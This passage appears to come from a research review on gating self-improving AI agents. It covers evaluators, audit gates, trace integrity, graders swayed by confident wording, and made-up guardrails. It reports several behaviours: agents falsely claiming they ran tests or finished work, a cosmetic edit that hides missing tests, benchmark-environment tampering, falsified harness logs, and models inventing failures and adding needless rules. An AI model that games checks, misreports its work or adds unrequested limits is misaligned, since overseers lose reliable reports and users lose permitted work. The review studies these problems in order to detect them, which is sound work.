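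The case for SEAL is somewhat stronger because it also worked on other games. In 12 more pairings of a model with a game, the real score was higher with SEAL than without protection in nine and tied in two. SEAL raised DeepSeek's Ms. Pac-Man score from 204 to 1,092. One of the nine improvements is doubtful because the paper reports GPT-5.5's unprotected Ms. Pac-Man score as both 879 and 779, and its score with SEAL, 801, lies between them. In both ties, the Pong programs lost every point with or without SEAL because there was no good version to protect.

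The audit can also be wrong. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted a version whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 but whose real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate rejected all 19 later proposals, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit. Those rejections were probably right, but they left the mistakenly accepted version in place. The run ended at 13.8, only 1.6 points above the unprotected run. The agent had learned little about what a better program would need, because it received only a one-word answer per round.

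### Accepting only proven improvements

A larger audit would make such mistakes rarer but would not rule them out, because it would still be a sample. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that avoids sampling by accepting an edit only if there is a proof that it helps. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after this design but uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

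The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function u that defines its goal. It searches systematically for a pair consisting of a rewrite and a proof of this statement:

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code)

"Keep the present code" covers everything the machine would do if it didn't switch, including finding an even better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a bigger one. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, and it holds only if the axioms are consistent. He also describes a weaker version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse. SEAL applies a similar rule, but it uses a sample of games instead of a proof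 and allows a small loss.

But the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem ensures that some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, and many others have proofs too long to find in time. An agent built on a language model would hardly ever change under this rule, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a model will respond to a new sentence in its instructions.

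Requiring a proof of improvement wouldn't rule out cosmetic edits either. If the utility function counts errors in the billing log, the line that hides timeouts provably improves the score.

### Limits on any automatic gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* what a gate could guarantee if its designer knew exactly what to measure. They call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. No program that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete if the agents it judges can be any programs.

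The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. An agent scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let p be an agent that outputs 0. Now consider a proposed replacement q that works like this:

```
run the gate on the pair (p, q)
if the gate accepts q, output 0
if the gate rejects q, output 1
```

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is no improvement on p. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

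Several obvious workarounds fail. A similar construction defeats even a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, without judging them all. A gate that decides partly at random and errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and adopt the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. Moser and colleagues describe secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker, a description that fits SEAL well. They add that a proposer can gradually learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions by observing which proposals it accepts and rejects.

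The result is less alarming than it sounds. It concerns the worst case, its techniques are decades old by the paper's own account, and no one has to build a loop that lets agents run forever. With a time limit and a fixed number of proposals, a gate can run every candidate and check which ones score higher within the limit. The trick with q then fails because running the gate takes longer than q's time limit. The theorem also doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

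What remains is the difference between the score within the time limit and the score the owner wants. The paper shows how far the two can drift apart with a constructed example. Suppose an agent can solve all of ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any of them within the limit. Each round, an edit makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Round | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved at all |
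|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that measures the first number without error accepts every edit, even though the second number falls by half. This can happen without anyone gaming the evaluation. Occasionally running the evaluation with a much longer limit would expose the loss. If the owner also wants speed, though, the fast agent might be the better one.

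A gate that requires proof of improvement can be sound, but the paper proves that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. To confirm that q improves on p, the gate needs a proof that p never outputs 1, and there may be no such proof if p runs forever.

### Letting the evaluator change too

A fixed audit can also become outdated, because the agent may reach the top score or learn what the audit rewards. Some work has no automatic test at all. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators improve along with the agents. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, under which each species keeps adapting because its competitors do.

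The search is divided into epochs, and within each epoch the same evaluator, such as a model that reviews code, judges every agent. Meanwhile, the system develops challenger evaluators and tests them on examples with known correct answers, such as code changes that the maintainers of real projects accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it has done better on those examples.

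The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on its successes and failures so far. An evaluator that got nine of ten examples right has an estimate of about 0.64, while one that got 80 of 100 right has about 0.73, so a short lucky streak isn't enough for a new evaluator to replace the current one. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from a lenient evaluator and a strict one aren't comparable.

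On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, this search produced a coding agent that solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Those percentages could come from as few as 28 tasks, in which case the gap would be two tasks. In this experiment, the reviewer only supplemented the ordinary tests the agent had to pass.

The results for writing research papers are more revealing, because there the reviewer was the only source of feedback. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best agent, compared with 21.8% from the agent trained against a fixed reviewer. The system's own reviewer was on the panel, but the other three also accepted more of the best agent's papers, so the lead doesn't depend on it. Acceptance rates varied widely, though, with one reviewer accepting 5% of the best agent's papers and another accepting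 86%. No human read any of the papers, so we don't know whether they got better or just more acceptable to language models.

In mathematics, the ranking depended on who graded the proofs. With the new system's own grader on the panel, its best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and a pipeline designed by people averaged 4.07. Without that grader, the agent averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. Fewer of the agent's proofs earned full marks, 48.3% compared with 55.0% of the pipeline's. All of these differences are small relative to their standard errors.

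Evaluators can develop biases. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as papers by people. Iacob and colleagues countered this by collecting the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and judged 80% of the labelled papers correctly. However, this method treats accepting any AI-written paper in the collection as a mistake, even if some deserved acceptance. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

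So this system doesn't contradict the finding that self-written tests are unreliable. Its evaluators change, but people supplied the labels used to decide which one takes over, and the agent that makes the edits sees results only from a separate set of training examples.

### Doing without labels

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such labels. One agent does the task, and a second, the Evaluator, uses tools to inspect the result, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet. An editor then revises both agents' instructions, checklists and skills. Much of this material is plain language, which makes the study unusually relevant to instruction files. But the editing happens within a single task and everything resets afterwards, so no edit is tested on later tasks.

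A new Evaluator replaces the old one only if a fixed reviewer prefers its findings on the same pieces of work, regardless of which report the reviewer reads first. A change to the working agent is kept only if the agent's fresh output under that change wins its comparisons, again in both orders.

The researchers tested this on 600 office tasks and graded the results afterwards:

| Method | Tasks passed |
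|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by a fixed Evaluator | 31.2% |
| Full method | 37.0% |
| Full method, but the Evaluator can't inspect anything new | 34.3% |
| Full method, but the Evaluator never changes | 35.4% |
| Search guided by the real benchmark scores | 42.6% |

More than half of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making six attempts and choosing one. Inspecting the work adds 2.7 points, and updating the Evaluator adds 1.6. The 1.6-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs, although the same pattern appeared on two other sets of tasks.

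The gate rejected 89.3% of the changes that made the output worse, compared with 71.2% for a version of the Red Queen method that Lin and colleagues had adapted to work without labels. Of the changes that the gate accepted and that had a clear effect, 22% still made the result worse. All the roles used the same model, so they can share a misunderstanding. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a wrong answer. An agent can partly tell whether it has improved if it examines the results of its work, but it did better with outside feedback.

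### Writing the verifier first

Another option is to have a model write the test before anyone attempts the task, so that the test can't be fitted to a particular answer. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a harness that does this from the task description and the starting files, without a solution or anyone's attempt at the task. They compared its verdicts with those of official benchmark tests, after removing tasks where the official test turned out to be faulty.

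Agreement is given as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, with missing verdicts counted as wrong. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Veritas scored 0.79, and the best of seven ordinary coding harnesses with the same model scored 0.73. The worst of the seven scored 0.16, so the quality of a generated test depends heavily on the instructions and tools around the model. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Veritas again scored highest, but only 0.47.

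It mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the generated tests accepted 45% of the reference solutions. In a self-improvement loop, tests like these would let few bad edits through but would also block many good ones. They would especially penalise an agent that finds a correct solution the test's author didn't expect. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet used the generated tests in such a loop, so it is unknown whether better agreement leads to better edits.

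Veritas includes nine short rules in plain language, such as judging outcomes and ignoring details that the task leaves open. Removing them cut agreement on the customer-service tasks from 0.79 to 0.25, because the model then wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. The researchers also let a loop propose changes to the harness, and kept a change only if it improved agreement on tasks set aside for validation. Four of 32 rounds produced a change that met this standard, and two of those changes added a new rule. This is one of the few cases where plain-language edits had to pass a test that the agent hadn't written.

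Another instruction is that if a requirement can be checked by comparing the files or database before and after the task, the model must rely on that comparison, even if the agent's messages contradict it. An agent can claim to have cancelled a booking when it hasn't, but the database will still contain the booking. This check works only if the agent can't tamper with the test environment. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the agent could modify the environment where the official tests ran.

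## How far can a trace be trusted as a record of what the agent did?

In a trace, the agent writes the reasoning, summaries and final report, while software logs the tool calls and their results. A program can also inspect the changed files and the end state (the code, documents or database as the agent leaves them). In the 100-task example, the agent claims in all 100 original reports that it ran the tests. The 30 false reports may use exactly the same words as the 70 true ones, so a reader can tell them apart only by checking the list of commands.

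| Part of the trace | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and summaries | What the agent wrote about its plans, sometimes including its purpose | That it followed those plans |
| Final report | What the agent told the user | That its claims are true |
| Tool calls and results | That a command ran and what it returned | That it was the right command, or that the log is complete |
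| File changes and end state | What the finished work looks like | How the agent produced it |

The limit in the last row matters whenever the process is part of the job. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that reproduced a published result can leave behind the same files as one that only wrote plausible code. Of the systems it surveys, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and traces that would show which happened.

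An agent's report is more trustworthy when it admits failure than when it claims success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checks the final reports of coding agents that built other agents against the record of their actions. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it. That pattern may not last in a loop where such admissions lower the score.

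Some agents produce contradictions of this kind much more often than others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared final messages with command logs for 14 coding-agent set-ups, with 18 runs each. Gemini CLI had a mismatch in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most set-ups had none. These counts include runs where the agent didn't mention a destructive command or ended with almost no report, so they don't measure how often agents make false claims about tests.

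### Who writes the record?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness writes the record. In a self-improvement loop, the agent edits the harness, so the record is not independent of the agent.

The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The method is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to work on time-stamping documents. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a made-up sentence. All 28 records passed verification because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

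Records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects any reply that contains more than one tool call, and it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had records with missing tool calls, either for this reason or for one other. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were from SWE-agent.

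Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal such gaps. The researchers made one change to a copy of each of 115 records and mixed the copies with the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

Keeping a second log outside the harness worked much better. The researchers logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and a program compared this log with the harness's own record. The harness had left out any entry that appeared only in the outside log and made up any entry that appeared only in its own record. On a set of runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

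Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that some kind of independent evidence is necessary. Suppose a person must approve every email an agent sends. In one scenario, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so someone who reads only the log can't tell whether every email was approved. A log can have integrity (nobody changed its entries) but lack completeness (every event has an entry).

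### Models that grade traces

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 931 runs by phone-operating agents to test models that grade traces. Human annotators judged about half of the runs successful. The models' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91% across combinations of six grading methods and five models.

Graders do worse when the agent wrongly claims success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 customer-service runs in which a program had compared the final database with the correct one. In 616 of them, about 6%, the agent claimed to have completed something it hadn't. Five models from 2024 and 2025 then graded a sample under several sets of instructions. Given one false success and one real success, the best model rated the false one as more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.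 Giving the grader the full task specification did not help.

The wording of the agent's closing message explains much of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the graders rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. Treating an admission of failure as a sign of failure is reasonable, but it also leads a loop to reject edit C, the instruction to say plainly whether the agent ran the tests. On a second benchmark, where agents wrote no closing message, graders also took longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of completion, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

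An experiment in *Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes close to measuring the effect of a cosmetic edit to a plain-language instruction. Two agents using the same model worked on 50 web tasks. One was told to describe problems plainly in its reasoning, and the other to sound confident and play them down. They succeeded about equally often, but two grading models overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points. People wrote both instructions, and no self-improvement loop selected between them, so the experiment shows what an agent could gain from such an edit but not how often a loop would produce one.

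The instruction might also have changed some of the agent's actions, so the researchers took 800 finished runs and rewrote only the reasoning, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. When the reasoning had a more confident tone, the share of failed runs that graders passed typically rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. When it contained false statements of progress, the share rose by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and one other grader. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced its increase from 27 points to 18.

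In the phone study, giving graders the agent's reasoning in addition to three screenshots improved accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and not at all for another. Leaving the reasoning out may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and it removes one way for wording to influence the score. The reasoning is still worth storing because it can show why an agent broke a rule.

The wording of the task also affects graders' verdicts. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), GPT-5.1 rated the same robot run a failure under one phrasing of the instruction and a success under another in 15% to 30% of cases, depending on the kind of rephrasing.

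A grader's accuracy can depend even more on what it reads than on how it reads it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-service desk with 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each contained one planted fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was the same as in the correct version, for example when the agent issued a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible. A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because its input was identical. When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

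Even then, the model rarely compared the reply with the steps. Some planted faults were invented promises to the customer, in four different wordings. The model caught one wording every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

### Which safeguards catch edit B?

In the example, edit A tells the agent to run the tests before reporting, and edit B tells it not to mention tests. The original score, the share of tasks without a false claim, was 70%. The table shows six safeguards applied to both edits.

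| Safeguard | Edit A | Edit B | Catches B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event record outside the agent's reach | 95 test runs on record | 70, as before | Only if the score uses the record |
| Matching claims to events | 95% | 100% | No |
| Counting a missing test run as a failure | 95% | 70% | Yes |
| Checking the end state | 66 tasks solved | 60, as before | Yes |
| Locking the logging and scoring code | No effect | No effect | No |
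| Reviewing instruction changes that affect reporting | Flagged, then accepted | Flagged, then rejected | Yes |

Software outside the harness writes the **event record**, an append-only log, so the agent can add events by acting but can't change or delete entries. Under edit B the log still contains 70 test runs, which is evidence that nothing improved. But the loop keeps B if its score depends on the claims in the reports.

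**Matching claims to events.** A program or model splits the agent's report into separate claims and looks for an event that supports each one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Sauron that does this for personal-assistant tasks. For every claim, Sauron must name a type of evidence and a location in the trace or the end state. A separate step fetches the original content from that location, compares exact values mechanically, and sends matters of interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and that content. In one example, a spending report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data in the trace gave $1,832.48.

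Sauron's own developers compared it with two rival graders on 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty and one clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the planted faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. The rivals, which had access to the full trace, detected 74% and 84% of the faults, with false-alarm rates of 7% and 13%. Every run came from the same agent model, so other agents may give different results. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025, in work that Sanayei and colleagues cite, that stated reasoning can become less informative when training optimises it. Checking the agent's account against events also guards against this problem.

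Claim matching can't catch edit B, however, because the original score already used it.

The remedy for missing evidence is to set each task's requirements before the agent starts and count a requirement as unmet if no event supports it. Sauron works this way. If one requirement is "the agent ran the project's tests", the original agent and edit B both get 70%, and edit A gets 95%.

If accurate reports are part of the job, the same rule can apply to them. Suppose every report must state whether the agent ran the tests, and leaving this out counts as a failure. The original reports score 70% and those from edit A score 95%. Edit B drops to zero, and edit C, which the first version of the rule would not reward, rises to 100%.

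**End state.** Checking the finished work confirms that B solved no additional tasks, but it is less conclusive about A. A's gain of six tasks could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about seven tasks if the two sets of runs were independent. The rise in test runs from 70 to 95 is about five times its standard error. The event record therefore shows that A changed the agent's behaviour, but showing that the change helped takes more tasks.

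The agent must not be able to edit the programs that write the log or compute the score. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a model rewrites programs. Google Cloud's guide to it, *Reward hacking prevention*, recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see and checking after each edit that nothing outside the editable section has changed. Extending this lock to the logging code would have blocked the removal of the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It would not block Edit B, which changes one line of plain language and leaves both programs unchanged.

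A reviewer examines any change to the instruction file that affects what the agent reports, logs or counts as an error. The loop then ignores any score based on the agent's reports and passes the edit only if it increased recorded test runs or solved tasks. The reviewer may flag edit A because it mentions reporting, but it passes because test runs went up. Edit B fails because it changes neither number.

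The model reviewers in Wang and colleagues' audit of harness tampering judged only code. An instruction such as "Keep reports short" may be harder to judge, because it could lead the agent to leave its tests out of the reports or to leave out only small talk. Running the agent with and without the instruction would show which it leaves out.

### Costs and blocked edits

The log takes up little space. A typical run in Sanayei and colleagues' study had 53 events, so a loop that tries 20 edits on 100 tasks would produce 2,000 runs and roughly 106,000 events. Stored tool outputs and copies of files take up much more space. Grading with a model is expensive. Sauron cost about $3 per run with the strongest model tested, or about $6,000 for 2,000 runs. Counting test commands with an ordinary program costs almost nothing.

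Privacy is a bigger concern, because the billing agent's trace contains customers' names and invoices. Zhao recommends that the second log hold only what the check needs. To show that tests ran, it might record the command, the time, the result and a hash of the tested files. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that encrypts sensitive contents and erases them after a set period. The chain covers only their hashes and the recorded decisions, so an auditor can still verify the chain after the contents are erased.

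A strict rule about missing evidence can also penalise honest work. In one of Zhao's examples, an approval log for one hour disappears during a move to new storage. Nobody can find an approval for an email sent in that hour, but reporting a violation would be wrong, because the approval may have existed. Zhao calls such a case undecidable. In an undecidable case, a loop can reject the edit without recording a violation.

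Gaps in the log can make a useless edit look good. If the recorder misses 20 of the original agent's 70 test runs because a script starts them, the original scores 50%. An edit that makes the agent start those tests directly would raise the score to 70% without any additional testing. As with the faulty billing alarm, the owner should repair the recorder and score both versions again. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log.

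Graders can also be too literal. Sauron's judgments differed from those of human annotators on 65 of 2,586 requirements, and in 48 of those cases it applied the requirement more strictly.

Faults in the checking software can do more damage. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the harness ran every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the correct reference program. This affected 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. The release gate treated those tests as failures of the software being tested.

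### When the test itself is poor

An event record can show that the agent ran a test, but not that the test was any good. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher's program could read the tool calls. The study still confirmed 13 reports that claimed too much, though they may not have come from the same steps.

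Sometimes the agent tests different code from the code it was asked to repair or the code it delivers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a run in which the tests used substituted code, so passing them didn't show that the agent had repaired the original. In one case from *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development examples, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Logging a hash of the files at each test run and comparing it with a hash of the delivered files would expose that mismatch.

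A hash can't reveal what the tests leave out. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to write a software library and could check their work against the tests. They passed by putting the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, while the library was missing or unused. Edit A has a similar weakness, because running the billing project's tests in 95 tasks instead of 70 won't catch a wrong discount if the tests never apply one.

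## Does a new rule in the instructions change anything?

An edit can also be useless because the failure it targets never happens. Suppose a customer buys the same cable on Monday and again on Thursday, so the invoice lists it twice. An editing model that reads the trace might classify this as a mistake and add "Remove duplicate items from invoices" to the instruction file. If nobody complains about double billing before or after the edit, the complaint count gives no grounds for rejecting the line. Shah and Kathrotia warn that optimisers that add a rule after a single failed run can add rules against failures that never happened. Over many rounds, such additions make instruction files long and contradictory.

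### A guard against an impossible failure

Wang and colleagues designed the board game in *Phantom Guardrails* to test for this. Each game has four moves, each marked in the record as legal or illegal. The three types of failure are a garbled move, a move off the board, and an illegal castling move (castling is a special chess move). The program that generates the games can't produce a castling move, so that failure occurs only if the researchers insert it by hand.

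A language model reads 12 recorded games and chooses from a menu of four guards. One repairs garbled moves, one adds harmless notes to the agent's view of the board, one blocks moves off the board, and one blocks a "special-rule violation". The last guard targets illegal castling, though the word "castling" doesn't appear in the menu. A separate program checks the game records to see whether a failure the model cites took place, so no person or model has to judge.

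| Games shown to the model | Runs that added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Illegal castling moves inserted | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a repeated square in some games | 15 of 60 |

The models can therefore use the guard correctly when there is something to guard against, but with the repeated squares they gave a made-up reason for using it. In one run, GLM-5.1 wrote that repeating a square "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice", though the game has no such rule.

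The 25% rate depends heavily on the choice of models. Each of the five models had 12 runs, and GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 cases, Qwen3.7-Max three and DeepSeek-V4-Pro one. Without GLM-5.1, the rate is 4 in 48, or about 8%. Three models that the researchers added later produced two cases in 36 runs. The experiment shows that a model can invent a failure and build a guard against it, but gives little evidence of how often a typical editing model would.

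The researchers then varied the set-up to find the cause. In single proposals, the guard appeared only when three conditions coincided:

- The pattern resembled a familiar rule. Many board games restrict repetition or occupied squares. When the researchers planted a repeated square in exactly four games, models added the guard in 13 of 60 runs. Three other patterns, such as moves to the corner squares, produced no cases in 180 runs.
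- The model didn't know that the list of rules was complete. A note saying that the labels covered every rule reduced the count from 15 to zero in 60 runs.
- The prompt presupposed failures. It described the records as "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. A version that spoke of "logged games" and asked which guards the records warranted also reduced the count to zero.

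A result of zero in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. GLM-5.1 produced most of the original cases, so these comparisons mainly show what stops that model. The remedies take little effort, though, and many real loops meet the last condition by design, since their editor receives failed traces with a request for a repair.

### Acceptance rules that count only failures

The score is the share of games without a failure. If all 12 games contain only legal moves, the score is 12/12 with or without the guard. An acceptance rule based only on this score therefore cannot distinguish a guard that was needed from one that wasn't.

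Wang and colleagues also ran a four-round loop in which the models could add guards but never remove them. The table compares three acceptance rules.

| The loop accepts a proposal if | Games | Runs with the needless guard after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| the score doesn't fall | Only legal moves | 11 of 60 |
| the score rises | Some real failures | 2 of 60 |
| the model names a real failure that the guard removes | Some real failures | 0 of 60 |

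Requiring a higher score blocks the needless guard when a model proposes it alone. But in two runs, the model proposed it together with two useful guards. The three together raised the score from 8 to 12, so the loop accepted them all. Scoring each guard separately would have blocked the needless one.

Under the strictest rule, the model had to name a game in which the failure occurred, and a program checked the claim. The useful guards still passed in all 60 runs. Real projects rarely have a program that can verify every failure, but the same idea can work with ordinary records. A project could require an editor that proposes the line about duplicate items to name an invoice that charged a customer twice for one order, then check the claim against the order database.

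When a loop never removes anything, even a small chance of accepting a needless guard adds up. If the chance is q per round, the chance of having accepted the guard within k rounds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The researchers measured q at about 5%, which gives 18% after four rounds and 64% after 20. The 20-round forecast is doubtful because it assumes a constant rate, but the rate varied by round and by model. The running totals after each round were 1, 8, 10 and 11, so most of the additions came in the second round, and two of the five models never added the guard.

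The model still added the guard in the loop, even though the loop's prompt didn't presuppose failures and included the perfect score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never added the guard when asked for a single proposal, but it did in five of 12 loop runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's role in a loop that only adds guards. That is plausible, but the cause is uncertain because the loop also differed from the single proposals in other ways. For example, the model was told in the loop that a judge would accept or reject its proposal.

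Allowing removal helps only if something other than the score prompts it. In a related experiment, models that simply took a second look at a set of guards removed the useless one 88% of the time. But when they received a list that wrongly gave a useful guard no credit, they deleted that guard 96% of the time, without checking whether the list was right.

Wang and colleagues argue that none of this is reward hacking, because reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it raises the score while lowering true performance, and the guard changed neither. This is true of the experiment, but only because the researchers wrote the guard themselves and limited it to castling. If GLM-5.1 had written its own guard, it would presumably have blocked repeated squares, which are legal. The line about duplicate items is similarly risky, because an agent that follows it might delete the second cable,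 which the customer did buy.

### Changed behaviour and better results

Running the same tasks with and without a rule shows what the rule does. *Phantom Guardrails* used recorded games, so it couldn't measure how a guard affects an agent's later choices. Several other studies have run working agents with and without written instructions.

A single written rule can have a very large effect. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), coding agents extended a program whose existing parts all followed one convention, for example in how they formatted identifiers, but the researchers wanted the opposite. The agents produced the desired format in none of 60 trials without guidance, in 38 with only a code example, and in 59 with a written rule. In a separate experiment, a rule in the instruction file worked in all 60 trials. These conditions are favourable because, unlike a line such as "Be careful with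 invoices", the rule was specific, was easy to check, and asked for something the agents wouldn't have done otherwise.

An agent can follow a new instruction without doing better work. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects with no instruction file, with the developers' own file, and with one written by a model. The agents explored more files and ran more tests when they had an instruction file. Compared with no file, the success rate was 2.4% higher on average with the developers' files and 2% lower with the model-written ones, but both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.21 and p = 0.37).

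Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such traces step by step in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 49 programming tasks once with a relevant skill file and once without. A program sorted each trace into events such as reading, writing and running commands. It then divided the trace into phases, lined up matching phases of the two runs, and recorded where the actions differed.

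The average share of tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and in 45 tasks it didn't change. Yet the program found 696 differences in behaviour and attached 522 labels to them, for example for copying unsuitable text from the skill or handling an extra special case. The pass rate moved so little partly because in 37 tasks the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill.

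One skill lowered the share of tests passed from 100% to 80%. Its last step was to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, the agent had gone on to validate the result. None of the program's five labels fitted this case, so counting harmful labels would not have revealed the only task in which the skill lowered the pass rate.

The 696 differences are hard to interpret because two runs under identical conditions also differ, and Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once. A second run without the skill would have shown how many differences to expect by chance. They call the comparison descriptive, not causal. Text that appears in the skill and in only one of the two traces is better evidence that the skill had an effect, but the detectors used to find it had not been checked against human judgement.

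### Testing rules one at a time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested whether the content of the rules matters. They took 58 programming tasks that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in one or two of three attempts, so that rules could either help or hurt. The agent then solved 50.0% of them without rules, and 63.8% with either expert-chosen rules or three random rule files from GitHub. Rules written for the wrong kind of software did slightly better than rules for the right kind (58.6% compared with 56.9%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of instructions makes the model more careful.

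None of these improvements was statistically significant on its own. The researchers rely instead on all seven sets of rules having beaten the run without rules. If the seven comparisons were independent, that would happen by chance only once in 128 times. But all seven sets were compared with the same run, so if that run scored low by chance, they would all look good. In the researchers' next experiment, the same 58 tasks without rules averaged 60.3% over three runs. Only two of the seven sets beat that figure, and four fell below it, so the rules may not have helped at all.

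To measure the effect of individual rules, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation on 35 of the tasks, removing one rule at a time from a file of 18. Removing any one of 11 rules changed the number of tasks solved by at most one. Removing any one of three others lowered it by at least two, and removing any one of the remaining four raised it by at least two. The largest change was a drop of seven tasks, when they removed "do not refactor unrelated code" (refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does). Such a result would be unusual in a single comparison (p = 0.016), but the probability that chance produces at least one in 18 comparisons could be as high as 28%.

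The three rules that helped were all prohibitions, and the four that hurt all told the agent to do something, such as "handle edge cases". Zhang and colleagues recommend that automatic optimisers favour prohibitions. The evidence for this is weak, because the pattern disappears if only effects of more than ten points are counted, and the tasks reward small corrections, which suits a rule against unnecessary changes. An optimiser that followed the advice would also favour edit B, "Do not mention tests", because it is a prohibition.

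Another of their tests shows how easily chance failures can be mistaken for harm caused by a rule. The researchers tested each of the 18 rules alone on 17 tasks that the agent usually solved, and the agent failed at least two tasks with 14 of the rules. But it also failed two when it repeated the tasks with no rules. At that failure rate, the agent would fail at least two tasks with about 11 of the 18 rules even if none of them had any effect.

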